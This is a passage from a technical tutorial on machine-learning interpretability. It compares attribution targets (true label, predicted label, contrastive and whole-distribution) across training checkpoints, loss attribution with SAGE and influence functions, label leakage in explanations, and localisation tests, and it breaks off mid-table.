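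In the husky example, suppose that only one weight changes between two checkpoints, lowering snow's contribution to the wolf logit from 2.5 to 0.9. The wolf logit drops to 2.9, just below the husky logit of 3.0, so the prediction changes to husky.

| Target | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the predicted label | (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) for wolf | (0, 2, 1) for husky |
| Logit of husky | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
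| Logit of wolf minus logit of husky | (2.5, −0.5, −0.5) | (0.9, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Log-probability of husky | (−1.95, 0.48, 0.38) | (−0.44, 0.44, 0.20) |

The network still uses snow, and the weights of the muzzle and ears haven't changed, but the predicted-label attributions suggest that it has stopped using snow and now relies more on the muzzle and ears. The husky logit doesn't reflect the change because the weight that changed belongs to wolf. The difference between the two logits shows exactly what changed, provided that we keep comparing husky with wolf after wolf is no longer the predicted label. If we recomputed the predicted label at the later checkpoint, the difference would be husky minus husky, which is zero.

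The log-probability of the true label is a good default because it doesn't require choosing a second class for comparison and still shows snow's effect weakening. Its values for the muzzle and ears also change slightly, since they depend on all the probabilities. To study one particular mistake, it is better to take the wrong class from a single checkpoint and attribute the difference between that class's score and the true label's at every checkpoint. Using each checkpoint's predicted label makes sense only if the question is what that checkpoint bases its decisions on, and the report should then state how many images changed predicted label. Whatever the target, the images, baseline, layer and colour scale should stay the same across checkpoints.

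### Experiments that follow attributions through training

In *Why Does It Look There?*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) used each checkpoint's own prediction as the target. They trained a ResNet-50 on handwritten digits and made Grad-CAM maps every 40 training steps. They sorted the image regions into 32 recurring patterns, such as a particular stroke, and related changes in each pattern's map values to changes in the class probabilities. The network appeared to separate 7 from 2 and 6 early on, and from 1 and 9 only later, because 1 and 9 share several strokes with 7.

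One pattern switched between supporting 7 and supporting 2 during training, which the researchers interpret as uncertain evidence. Some of the switching could come from the choice of target, because the map explains the predicted class's score and so changes target whenever the prediction changes from 2 to 7. Repeating the analysis with the map for 7 at every checkpoint would show how much of the switching comes from this. Further training on altered versions of images that contained uncertain patterns reduced the confusions between the most confused pair of classes by about 5 on the digits and 23 on CIFAR-10.

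*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026) describes a small network that predicts whether the rank of an elliptic curve, which is defined by a type of cubic equation, is 0 or 1. The rank is roughly a measure of how many rational solutions the equation has. The input is one number for each of the 1,229 primes below 10,000, based on how many solutions the equation has modulo that prime. After ten epochs, the network reached 99.88% accuracy on new curves.

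For each class, the tutorial averages the gradient of the class's logit over the curves that the network assigns to that class. The resulting maps are noise after epoch 1. By epoch 4, they are smooth, and the maps for the two classes are roughly opposite. By epoch 7, the largest values are at the small primes, where the average inputs of the two classes differ most.

Opposite signs in the two classes' attribution maps are a useful indication that the network has learned something. With two classes and the usual loss, each training step changes the final-layer weights of the two classes by equal and opposite amounts. The sum of the weights therefore stays at its random starting value while their difference grows, which makes the maps more nearly opposite as the network learns.

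Two choices make the comparison between epochs less certain. Howard and colleagues scale each map to its own maximum, so the noise at epoch 1 could be very faint. They also average over the curves that the model assigns to each class, and that set changes whenever predictions change. Averaging over the curves that truly have each rank, on one common scale, would remove both problems. The final concentration at small primes is probably reliable, since at nearly 100% accuracy the assigned and true groups are almost the same.

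Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, compared maps from partly trained networks with maps from the finished ones, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. For Grad-CAM and for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each image, similarity to the final map rose with accuracy. Daroya et al. conclude that these methods can reflect a network's progress. But if the maps explain the predicted label, similarity could rise just because later checkpoints more often predict the same class as the finished network. Using the true label for every map would separate the two effects.

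Their test also requires a map to change whenever the prediction does. This is reasonable for maps of the predicted label but not for maps of the true label's logit. In the husky example, the prediction changes, but the attribution for the husky logit correctly stays the same.

Both studies lack an independent record of what the network used at each stage. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, created one by randomly assigning labels to images of pairs of similar bird species, then adding an artifact, such as a watermark or a blur, to the images of one class. The birds carried no information about the labels, so a network trained on these images could beat 50% accuracy only by using the artifact. As accuracy rose during training, the share of attribution inside the altered region should have risen too.

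The share of attribution in the region rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks, and the trend was weak or noisy for the other methods and artifacts. Even when accuracy exceeded 95%, no method consistently placed nearly all of its attribution in the region. A map that barely changes between checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the network has barely changed. Choosing the other label would not have changed these results if the target was a probability, because the two attributions would have differed only in sign and Zhou and colleagues used absolute values.

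In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the attribution target fixed across checkpoints of a language model, Olmo-3-7B-Think. They took instruction-following failures from step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and chose a wrong and a right token for each failure. They then attributed the difference between those two tokens' logits at 12 later checkpoints: eight from supervised fine-tuning, one after training on preferred and rejected answers, and three from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

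The wrong token's lead shrank steadily on average. The largest change in the attributions came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mainly because the request and the answer so far supported the wrong token less. Another clear drop followed between steps 8,000 and 10,000. The instruction's contribution moved towards the right token more gradually, and reinforcement learning changed the attributions only modestly. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model learned to attend more to the task and rely less on continuing its earlier text.

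Because the tokens are fixed, the improvement can't come from a change of target. But part of it could come from having selected failures, as in the comparison of model sizes. Some of the leads were probably unusually large at step 1,000 by chance, so they would tend to shrink at the next checkpoint even without real progress. The largest change did come immediately after the selection. The drop after step 8,000 is harder to explain this way.

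To find out, researchers could select a second set of failures at step 8,000 and measure the wrong token's lead at earlier and later checkpoints. If training gradually corrects such errors, the lead should be larger at the earlier checkpoints and smaller at the later ones. If selection explains most of the fall, the lead should be largest at step 8,000.

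## Attributing the loss to features and to training examples

An attribution of the loss shows which features made the model more or less accurate, because the loss depends on the true label. An attribution of a class score shows only which features raised or lowered that score. A feature that lowers the loss moves the prediction toward the true label, and one that raises the loss moves it away. For a single classified example, the loss attribution is the attribution of the true label's log-probability with its sign reversed.

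The loss has the same meaning for every example, whatever its class, so we can average its attributions over a dataset. Averages of class-score attributions are harder to interpret because positive and negative values cancel. People often average the absolute values instead, which measures how much a feature changes the output, regardless of whether the change makes the prediction better or worse.

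### An influential feature that makes a model worse

Suppose a model predicts a number instead of a class. The correct answer is $y = x_1$, but the model outputs $x_1 + x_2$. The two features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The Shapley values of the output are $x_1$ and $x_2$, so on average the two features look equally important.

To attribute the squared error instead, we measure it with each set of features available and replace a missing feature by its mean.

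| Features available | Output | Average squared error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | $x_2$ | 2 | −1 |
| Both | $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 0 |

Adding $x_1$ reduces the error by 1 and adding $x_2$ increases it by 1, whichever is added first, so their Shapley shares of the error reduction are +1 and −1. The shares add up to zero because the model is no more accurate than one that always predicts 0.

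If we measure the error against the model's own output instead of $y$, both shares become +1. This is the regression counterpart of replacing the true label with the predicted label. Both features help to reproduce the model's output, but only $x_1$ helps to predict $y$.

A useless feature can still get a positive share on a single example. If $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the correct answer is 2 and the model outputs 3. The shares are 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, because $x_2$ on its own moves the output from 0 towards 2. If $x_2$ is −1 instead, the shares are 6 for $x_1$ and −3 for $x_2$. The harm done by $x_2$ becomes clear only when we average over many examples.

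### SAGE

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, turned this calculation into a general method called SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance. When only the features in a set $S$ are available, SAGE averages the model's output over the values that the missing features could take, given the available ones:

$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

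The value of the set is the amount by which it reduces the average loss $\ell$, compared with always giving the model's average output:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big]$$

The SAGE values are the Shapley values of $v$, and they add up to the total reduction in loss from using all the features. Since Shapley values are linear, we would get the same numbers by averaging the Shapley values of the loss on each example. But Covert and colleagues found that this took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations as their sampling algorithm, which estimates the averages directly.

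For a classifier that couldn't be improved, SAGE measures information. Such a classifier outputs the actual probability of each label given the features. Averaging over the missing features gives the actual probability given the remaining ones, so the restricted model is also the best possible. With the usual loss, its average loss is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X_S)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the features in $S$. The value of the set is then

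$$v(S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S) = I(Y; X_S)$$

This is the mutual information between the label and the features. Each SAGE value is a weighted average of $I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$, the information feature $i$ adds about the label once the features in $S$ are known. Mutual information is never negative, so an optimal model has no negative SAGE values. Covert and colleagues show that optimal models also have no negative values under squared error. The share of −1 in the example above therefore shows that the model could be better. In an undertrained model, SAGE measures what the model gains from each feature, which may be far less than the feature could provide.

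Several features can carry the same information. If $x_1$ records the fair coin toss that sets the label and $x_2$ copies $x_1$, each feature gets half a bit, even if the model reads only $x_1$. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) argue instead, in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, that a feature should get zero importance exactly when it adds nothing to the others. In their example, one feature determines the output and a second has no effect on it, but the two have a correlation of 0.6, so the second gets a positive SAGE value. For an ideal model, its share is 18% of the total, because it explains 36% of the variance on its own and nothing once the first feature is known.

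Covert and colleagues accept that SAGE can credit a feature the model doesn't use, and consider this desirable in some cases. But their software fills in missing features with values drawn from the whole dataset, ignoring the values of the features that are present. With this shortcut, SAGE would assign the second feature zero for an ideal model in the correlated example. The SAGE values then reflect how the model works, which is usually what someone debugging it needs to know, more than the information in the data. The software may, though, test the model on combinations of values that never occur.

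To check the values, Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand subsets of features from each of five datasets and compared each model's performance with the total SAGE value of its features. The correlation was 0.99 on bank-marketing data but only 0.49 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They also evaluated a permutation test, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures how much accuracy drops. Its correlations were within 0.004 of SAGE's on all five datasets, so SAGE had only a small advantage in this comparison, although the permutation test gave noisy and often negative values to pixels in the centre of the digits.

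### Finding a data fault after deployment

Loss attributions can also reveal when a feature stops working as it did during training. Lundberg and colleagues tested this on hospital records in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), later published in a journal as *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020). They trained a model on one year of records to predict how long procedures would take, then simulated its deployment on the next three years. Partway through the simulation, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a software fault.

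The overall loss did not reveal the swap, but the share of the loss attributed to the room 6 feature clearly showed when it happened. This is probably because the swap affected only procedures in two rooms, while the overall loss also varies with everything else that makes procedures hard to predict. The attribution separates the room's effect from most of that variation.

The researchers also found two problems they hadn't planted. The loss attributed to general anaesthesia spiked briefly, which they traced to a temporary configuration problem in the electronic records. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, lowered the loss at first but gradually began to raise it, because changes in technology and staffing had altered how long a treatment for the disorder took.

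These two discoveries are stronger evidence than the planted fault, because nobody knew in advance which feature to look at. A count of false alarms would show how practical the method is, since a hospital monitoring hundreds of features will see some jump by chance.

Covert and colleagues ran a similar test with SAGE on the bank-marketing data. When they shifted the month by one, its SAGE value fell far below its value on the validation data. Recording call length in seconds or hours instead of minutes also visibly changed its SAGE value.

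*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a study of emergency department admissions during COVID-19, attributes the predicted admission risk instead of the loss. It proposes averaging the attributions over fixed periods to track each feature's importance. This doesn't require the outcomes, so it can start immediately, but it can't show whether a feature has become misleading. If the correct answer in the earlier example changed from $x_1$ to $-x_1$, the attributions of the output would still be $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the loss share of $x_1$ would fall from +1 to −3.

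Monitoring the loss requires true labels, which can take time to arrive. A hospital learns the same day how long an operation took, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan.

### Influence on the loss of a test example

The loss on a test example also depends on the network's weights, and therefore on the examples that shaped them. The influence of a training example is the change in the test loss that would result from giving the training example slightly more weight. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give the formula that Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017:

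$$I(i \to t) = -\nabla_\theta L_t^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L_i$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L_i$ is the loss on training example $i$ and $L_t$ is the loss on the test example. The matrix $H$ describes how the average training loss curves around the current weights. Multiplying its inverse by $-\nabla_\theta L_i$ estimates how the weights would move if example $i$ counted for more, and multiplying that result by $\nabla_\theta L_t$ gives the estimated change in the test loss. A negative value means that the training example helps reduce the test loss.

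The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum. If training stopped early, the loss may still curve downwards in some directions. Koh and Liang therefore added a constant to the diagonal of $H$, which makes the calculation possible but changes the problem slightly.

Bacha and George mainly use a simpler score called Grad-Cos, which leaves out $H$ and measures the cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients. Here a positive score means the training example helps, because a training step that lowers the loss on that example also lowers the test loss.

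Both formulas use the label of the training example, in $L_i$, and the label of the test example, in $L_t$. The training label always stays as recorded because the network trained on it, but we can replace the test label. When $L_t$ uses the true label $y$, the training examples that raise it made the correct answer less likely. To find the training examples that support the answer the network gave, we use the predicted label $\hat{y}$ and look for those that lower $L_t$.

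The last layer of a classifier shows how the two questions differ. If this layer computes the logits from an internal vector $h$, the gradient of $-\log p_c$ with respect to its weights is $(p - e_c)h^{\top}$, where $p$ is the vector of probabilities and $e_c$ has a 1 for class $c$ and zeros elsewhere. For a training example with label $k$, the product of the two gradients is

$$\big[(p_t - e_c)\cdot(p_i - e_k)\big]\,(h_t \cdot h_i)$$

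The first factor depends on the labels, and the second measures how similar the network's representations of the two images are. For the husky in the snow, the network gives wolf, husky and fox probabilities of 0.766, 0.171 and 0.063. Suppose there is one training photograph of each class, all equally similar to the test photograph ($h_t \cdot h_i = 1$), and the network gives each training photograph's own label a probability of 0.7 and each of the other two labels 0.15. A positive value below means that the training photograph makes the target label more likely.

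| Training photograph | Target: husky (true label) | Target: wolf (predicted label) | Wolf minus husky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | −0.34 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Husky | 0.37 | −0.08 | −0.45 |
| Fox | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |

The wolf photograph makes the correct label less likely and the wrong one more likely. The fox photograph makes both labels less likely by the same amount, so it did not affect the choice between them, and its value in the contrastive column is zero. The fox would appear in a search for harmful examples with the true label as the target, but not in a search for examples that support the prediction.

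With only two classes, this third kind of example does not exist. The gradients for the two labels point in opposite directions, so changing the label reverses the ranking of the training examples.

### A sheep classified as a dog

Bacha and George add a second step to show which part of an influential training image matters. They differentiate the Grad-Cos score with respect to the training image's pixels, which gives a heat map of that image instead of the test image. Most of their examples use a ResNet-18 that they trained further on Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object.

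In one case, the network classified a sheep as a dog. Bacha and George measured the loss with the true label, sheep, and looked for the training images with the lowest scores. The two most harmful were a photograph of a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and one of a dog and a sheep together. In the second photograph, the heat map marked the dog. They conclude that the network relied on the dog regions when it classified the sheep.

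Because the target is "sheep", the score shows only that another training step on either image should make "sheep" less likely for the test photograph. The images may not make "dog" more likely, since some other class could gain instead. Repeating the calculation with "dog" as the target would test this. Removing both training images and retraining the network would be a stronger test, because the score describes one further step from the finished network, not the training that produced it.

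Bacha and George tested the heat maps on CIFAR-10. They trained a small network for ten epochs on 90% of the training set and held the rest in reserve. For each of 50 random test images, they found the 20 reserve images with the highest scores, for a total of 1,000 pairs. In each reserve image, they kept only the pixels with the highest values on the heat map and replaced the rest with the dataset's mean. They then took one training step on the altered image and measured the change in the test image's loss. As a control, they kept random pixels instead.

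| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, random pixels | Change in test loss, highest-valued pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highest-valued pixels lowered the loss more than random ones at every level up to 70%, although the difference at 70% was not statistically significant. The pixels the map marks seem to carry more of a helpful image's effect. But the confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 1,000 pairs as independent even though each test image appears in 20 of them.

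The test also covers only helpful images, while the explanation of the sheep depends on harmful ones. A test of harmful images would take those with the lowest scores and check whether their highest-valued pixels raise the loss more than random pixels do.

In another of Bacha and George's experiments, training examples revealed a feature that no heat map of the test image could show. They trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training images of sheep. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep. Changing Grad-CAM's target from cow to sheep couldn't have revealed the square, because the test image didn't contain one. The most influential training images were of sheep with the square, and their heat maps highlighted the square.

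### Right and wrong answers in vision-language models

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of analysis to models that answer questions about images. The paper studied two small open models, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E2B-it, on captions, chest X-rays and GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs.

The MOSAIC method inserts a sparse autoencoder into the model, a network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a small number of active units called latents. Many latents correspond to something recognisable. MOSAIC estimates each training example's influence on the loss of a target example, then divides that influence among the latents. It can also show which words and image regions of the training example activated the latents.

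Yao and colleagues compared one GQA question that a model answered correctly with one it answered incorrectly. For the correct answer, the influential training examples and latents matched the relevant part of the picture. For the incorrect answer, the influential examples and latents concentrated on conspicuous visual evidence associated with the mistake. The researchers suggest that the method can help diagnose why a model relied on the wrong evidence.

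Interpreting the incorrect case depends on which answer the loss was computed on, which the paper doesn't state explicitly. The method first selects the training examples whose loss gradients align most with the target's, and these tend to support the target answer. If that answer was the model's own, the selected examples show where support for the mistake came from. If it was the dataset's answer, the selection would favour examples that support the correct answer and could leave out those most responsible for the error. The final ranking uses the absolute size of the influence, so a high position doesn't show whether an example raised or lowered the loss.

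The captioning models trained on captions written by people, but the paper states that in one test, which removed latents to see which ones mattered, the target was the model's own caption. This test measures whether a latent supports what the model wrote, even if the caption is wrong.

On GQA with Gemma, removing the 256 latents with the greatest influence changed 38.3% of the answers, compared with 8.3% for the 256 most active latents. This is good evidence that the latents selected by influence matter to the model's answers. Showing that the selected training examples caused those answers would require retraining the model without them.

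The approximation used for $H$ also affects which training examples rank as most influential. When Yao and colleagues tried a standard iterative method, the top ten examples after 10 iterations and the top ten after 160 had none in common. They chose a different approximation, which closely matched exact calculations in small test cases. Researchers who list influential examples should therefore state how they approximated $H$ and which answer they used as the target.

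### When there is no true label

Without a true label, we can't calculate the loss, so we can't tell which features or training examples increased it. We can still find the training examples that support the predicted label, or any other label. If the network gives wolf and husky similar probabilities for an unlabelled photograph, we could report the most harmful training examples for each possible true label. If the animal is a husky, those may be the photographs of wolves in snow.

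It may seem possible to avoid the choice by averaging over all the labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities. But the loss gradients then cancel exactly:

$$\sum_c p_c \nabla \log p_c = \sum_c \nabla p_c = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Every training example would get an influence of zero. The model's probabilities alone can't reveal which way it is wrong.

Averaging the loss of the predicted label over a dataset gives credit to any feature that makes the model more confident, as when $x_2$ received +1 for reproducing the model's own output. SAGE values computed this way would show which features the model relies on, but not which ones make it accurate.

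Measuring accuracy requires labels, but not for every example. SAGE needs only an average over the data, so people can label a random sample and estimate the values from that. The sample must be random because labeling only low-confidence predictions would leave the model's high-confidence mistakes out of the average.

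## Scoring and showing explanations without giving away the label

Using the true label as the target is reasonable for investigating a known mistake. It causes trouble when we score the explanation by how well it predicts that same label, or show it to someone who has to judge whether the model is right.

Most explanations show only part of the input, such as the brightest areas of a heat map or a few highlighted phrases. If the target is the true label, features that count against that label get low values and are left out. The remaining features can make the label look more likely than the whole input does. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call this label leakage in *Don't be fooled*. In their example, a patient's discharge note suggests a 55% chance of returning to hospital. The note says the patient "denies chest pain", and if the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may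 appear to be 80%.

### What each label can give away

Jethani and colleagues compare how well the displayed features and the whole input predict the true label. They use the expected log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Better predictions have values closer to zero. They prove three results:

- An explanation made with the true label can predict that label better than the whole input does.
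- An explanation that depends only on the input can't do this on average. This covers explanations made with the predicted label, because the model computes that label from the input.
- An explanation made with the predicted label can still make that label look more likely than it is for particular inputs.

A small example shows all three. The label is the result of a fair coin toss. Two signals each report the result correctly 80% of the time, independently of each other given the result. The model uses both signals and predicts at random when they disagree. The explanation shows only the signal that favours the selected class, or a random one if the two agree. The reader takes this signal at face value and gives the side it favours a probability of 0.8.

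Both signals are right in 64% of cases, both are wrong in 4%, and they disagree in the other 32%. When they agree, the side they point to is correct with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. When they disagree, each side has a probability of 0.5.

| What the reader sees | Expected log-likelihood | How often the reader's best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | $0.64\ln 0.94 + 0.04\ln 0.06 + 0.32\ln 0.5 \approx -0.374$ | 80% |
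| The signal chosen with the true label | $0.96\ln 0.8 + 0.04\ln 0.2 \approx -0.279$ | 96% |
| The signal chosen with the predicted label | $0.80\ln 0.8 + 0.20\ln 0.2 \approx -0.500$ | 80% |

When the true label determines which signal is shown, the reader sees a wrong signal only if both are wrong. A reader who believes the displayed signal is then right 96% of the time, although nobody could do better than 80% using the two signals alone. The extra accuracy comes from using the label to choose which signal to hide.

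When the predicted label selects the signal, the score is lower than for the whole input. Jethani and colleagues use the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to prove that this always holds on average. Selecting features from the input alone can discard information about the label but can't add any.

The predicted label can still mislead the reader in individual cases. The reader always sees one signal and a probability of 0.8, but the real probability is 0.5 when the signals disagree and 0.94 when they agree. The displayed signal is right 80% of the time overall, so these errors cancel on average, and a calibration check over the whole dataset would not detect them.

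Showing negative values removes much of the problem. If the target is the probability of heads and the signals disagree, their Shapley values are +0.3 and −0.3, so a reader who sees both knows that the evidence conflicts. Grad-CAM's ReLU removes the −0.3, and so does any display that shows only the highest values.

### Tests on medical data

Jethani and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on three kinds of medical data to see whether leakage occurs in practice. One network detected right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Another graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. A third used hospital discharge notes to predict whether patients would return within 30 days.

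Their measure works like an insertion score, but averages the log-likelihood of the true label instead of a probability. They made the predictions with a separate network trained on inputs with random parts missing, so incomplete inputs resembled its training data. They used the same network to score every method, because a network retrained for each explanation could learn to predict the label from the shape of the missing area.

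Seven of the methods, including SHAP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, explain one selected class. On all three datasets, many of these methods gave better predictions of the label from a subset of the features than from all of them when the true label was the target. Selecting the true label can also inflate its insertion scores on misclassified images.

Scores could also exceed the full-input score without leakage if the scoring network is more accurate with fewer features. Jethani and colleagues checked this with methods that don't use the true label and so can't leak it on average. Two of these methods also slightly exceeded the full-input score, one on the retinal photographs and one on the discharge notes, but by less than the true-label methods did. This suggests that leakage caused most of the true-label methods' excess, although the scoring network could instead be making larger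 errors on the particular subsets those methods select.

### Explaining the whole distribution

Jethani and colleagues propose replacing the single class with the model's whole distribution over classes. Their method SHAP-KL computes Shapley values for

$$v(S) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_S)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities based on the features in $S$ are from those based on the whole input, and is zero when they are equal. A feature therefore gets a high value if including it brings all the class probabilities closer to the model's full prediction, whichever class it favours.

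In the coin example, the two signals each get about 0.23 when they agree and zero when they disagree. The zeros are correct for this target, because conflicting signals leave the probabilities where they started. But two uninformative signals would also get zeros, so the reader can't tell conflicting evidence from missing evidence. The signed values for heads, +0.3 and −0.3, show the difference.

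The tests gave mixed results when the single-class methods used the predicted label. The fairest comparison is between methods that differ mainly in their target. SHAP-S is the single-class counterpart of SHAP-KL, and FastSHAP is the single-class counterpart of FastSHAP-KL, which trains a network to estimate Shapley values quickly. Test results closer to zero are better.

| Method | Target | ECGs | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
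|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | Whole distribution | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| SHAP-S | Predicted label | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP-KL | Whole distribution | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP | Predicted label | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |

Explaining the whole distribution helped on the ECGs, and with FastSHAP-KL it helped greatly on the retinal photographs. On the discharge notes, the single-class versions did slightly better, but all the methods scored close together, between −0.635 and −0.614. Giving every patient a 50% chance would score −0.693.

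REAL-X, an older method that also uses the whole distribution, had the best score on the ECGs, but Grad-CAM for the predicted label was only 0.001 behind. REAL-X did worse than every method except Grad-CAM on the retinal photographs, and the researchers couldn't get it to train on the discharge notes. In theory, the method with the best possible score considers the whole distribution, but none of the available methods optimises that score directly. Jethani and colleagues therefore recommend whole-distribution methods over true-label explanations, but leave open whether to prefer them to predicted-label explanations.

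They also defend explaining a single class, provided it is the same class for every example. They illustrate this with a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing. A chemist who wants to design such a molecule needs to know what raises the score for "inhibits growth", including in molecules that don't inhibit growth.

Explaining a fixed class can't leak the label, because the choice of class doesn't depend on the label. In the coin example, suppose the explanation always shows the signal that best supports heads. The reader then sees a signal for tails only when both signals favour tails. This would lead a reader who didn't know the rule to overestimate the evidence for heads, but a reader who knows it can correct for this, since the chance of heads is 73% when the displayed signal favours heads and 6% when it favours tails. If the explanation instead showed the signal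 that best supports the true label, a reader who knew the rule would learn the label almost every time.

### Which label localisation tests use

Researchers also score heat maps by checking whether they mark the right object, and these tests differ in the label they use. In the pointing game, the attribution method receives the true label, regardless of what the network predicts. The map counts as a hit if its highest point lies inside an object of that class.

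Selvaraju and colleagues objected that this version does not test whether a method can detect that a class is absent. They made maps for the network's top five predictions and rejected a class if the highest value in its map was below a threshold. Rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and an older method, c-MWP, scored 60.30%. Their version requires the raw maps, because rescaling every map to a maximum of 1 would give all classes the same highest value, and a threshold could not separate them.

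In weakly supervised localisation, a network trained only on image labels must draw a box around the object. *Rethinking the Route Towards Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) defines the two usual scores. For "GT-known" localisation, the method receives the true class, and the overlap between its box and the annotated box must be at least half of the total area the two cover. For "top-1" localisation, the box must meet the same standard and the network's top-ranked class must be correct. *Inter-Image Communication for Weakly Supervised Localization* (2020) prefers the GT-known score for comparing methods because classification errors don't affect it.

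Selvaraju and colleagues report top-1 and top-5 results for Grad-CAM and its predecessor, CAM, which works only with certain network designs and so required a modified, retrained VGG-16. We can use these results to estimate the GT-known scores. A top-5 result is correct if the true class is among the five predictions and the box from that class's map is right. The GT-known score is therefore at least as high as the top-5 score, and any difference comes from images whose true class is outside the top five.

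| Share of ImageNet validation images | Grad-CAM | CAM |
|---|---|---|
| First choice of class is right | 69.62% | 66.60% |
| First choice and its box are right (top-1 localisation) | 43.49% | 42.80% |
| True class is in the top five and its box is right | 53.59% | 54.86% |
| Possible range for GT-known localisation | 53.6–64.5% | 54.9–67.1% |

Giving Grad-CAM the true class raises its score by 10 to 21 percentage points, so the same maps look much better or worse depending on which label the test uses.

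The choice can also change which method scores higher. Grad-CAM has the better top-1 score, which Selvaraju and colleagues count in its favour, but the network used with it also classifies more images correctly. Among the images that each network classified correctly, the box was right for 62.5% with Grad-CAM and 64.3% with CAM. The two groups of images aren't identical, so this doesn't prove that CAM locates objects better, but Grad-CAM's lead could come entirely from the classifier. *ViTOL* (2022) warns that better classification raises top-1 localisation even if the boxes don't improve.

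Limiting the test to correct predictions can shift the results in either direction. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) made Grad-CAM maps for abnormalities that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. With a convolutional network, the peak of the map fell inside the marked area for 54.1% of all the abnormalities and 68.7% of those the network had detected. With a vision transformer, it did so for 36.8% of all the abnormalities and 15.1% of those detected.

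Neither test measures whether a map is faithful to the network. If snow made a network classify a husky as a wolf, an accurate map for "wolf" should mark the snow, but a localisation test would count that as a miss. A hit for "husky" on the same photograph would suggest that the network found evidence for the true label on the dog, but it would not explain the mistake. Cai notes that earlier studies often used the true label or kept only correctly classified images, which is reasonable for testing whether a map finds the object. These choices are poorly suited to studying errors, because a map for the true label does not show why the network predicted another one, and a set of correctly classified images contains no errors to study.

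### Can people spot errors from the maps?

People may use a map quite differently from how an automatic test does. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) first trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after swapping the labels of 10% of the training images. They then compared its maps for the mislabelled images with maps of the same images from a network trained on the correct labels.

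The maps looked much alike. Each method's average visual similarity score was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the images are identical. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods might not help find mislabelled examples.

This comparison is between two networks, not between maps for the true and the recorded label in one network. A network can ignore a wrong label if most similar images have the right one, and then its maps should stay the same. Visual similarity is also a loose measure, since in another of their tests, gradient maps from networks trained on different datasets had a visual similarity of 0.70 although their pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated. So the result is better evidence of what a person would notice than of what the maps contain.

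Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and attribution maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on wrong labels.

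The participants clearly noticed the bad model, but most said they had judged it by its predicted labels, not by the maps. Most gave the same reason for a model whose top layer had been reset and for one tested on unfamiliar breeds. The maps mattered more for a model that relied on the background. Most participants said its maps didn't mark what they expected, yet the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some still recommended it.

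These participants could often see for themselves that a breed was wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hid the class names in *HIVE* to find out what people learn from the maps alone. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw a prediction's explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four classes and chose the class they thought was correct, then the class they thought the model had predicted. When the model was wrong, the four included both the predicted and the true label. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM.

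| Result | Bird species | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
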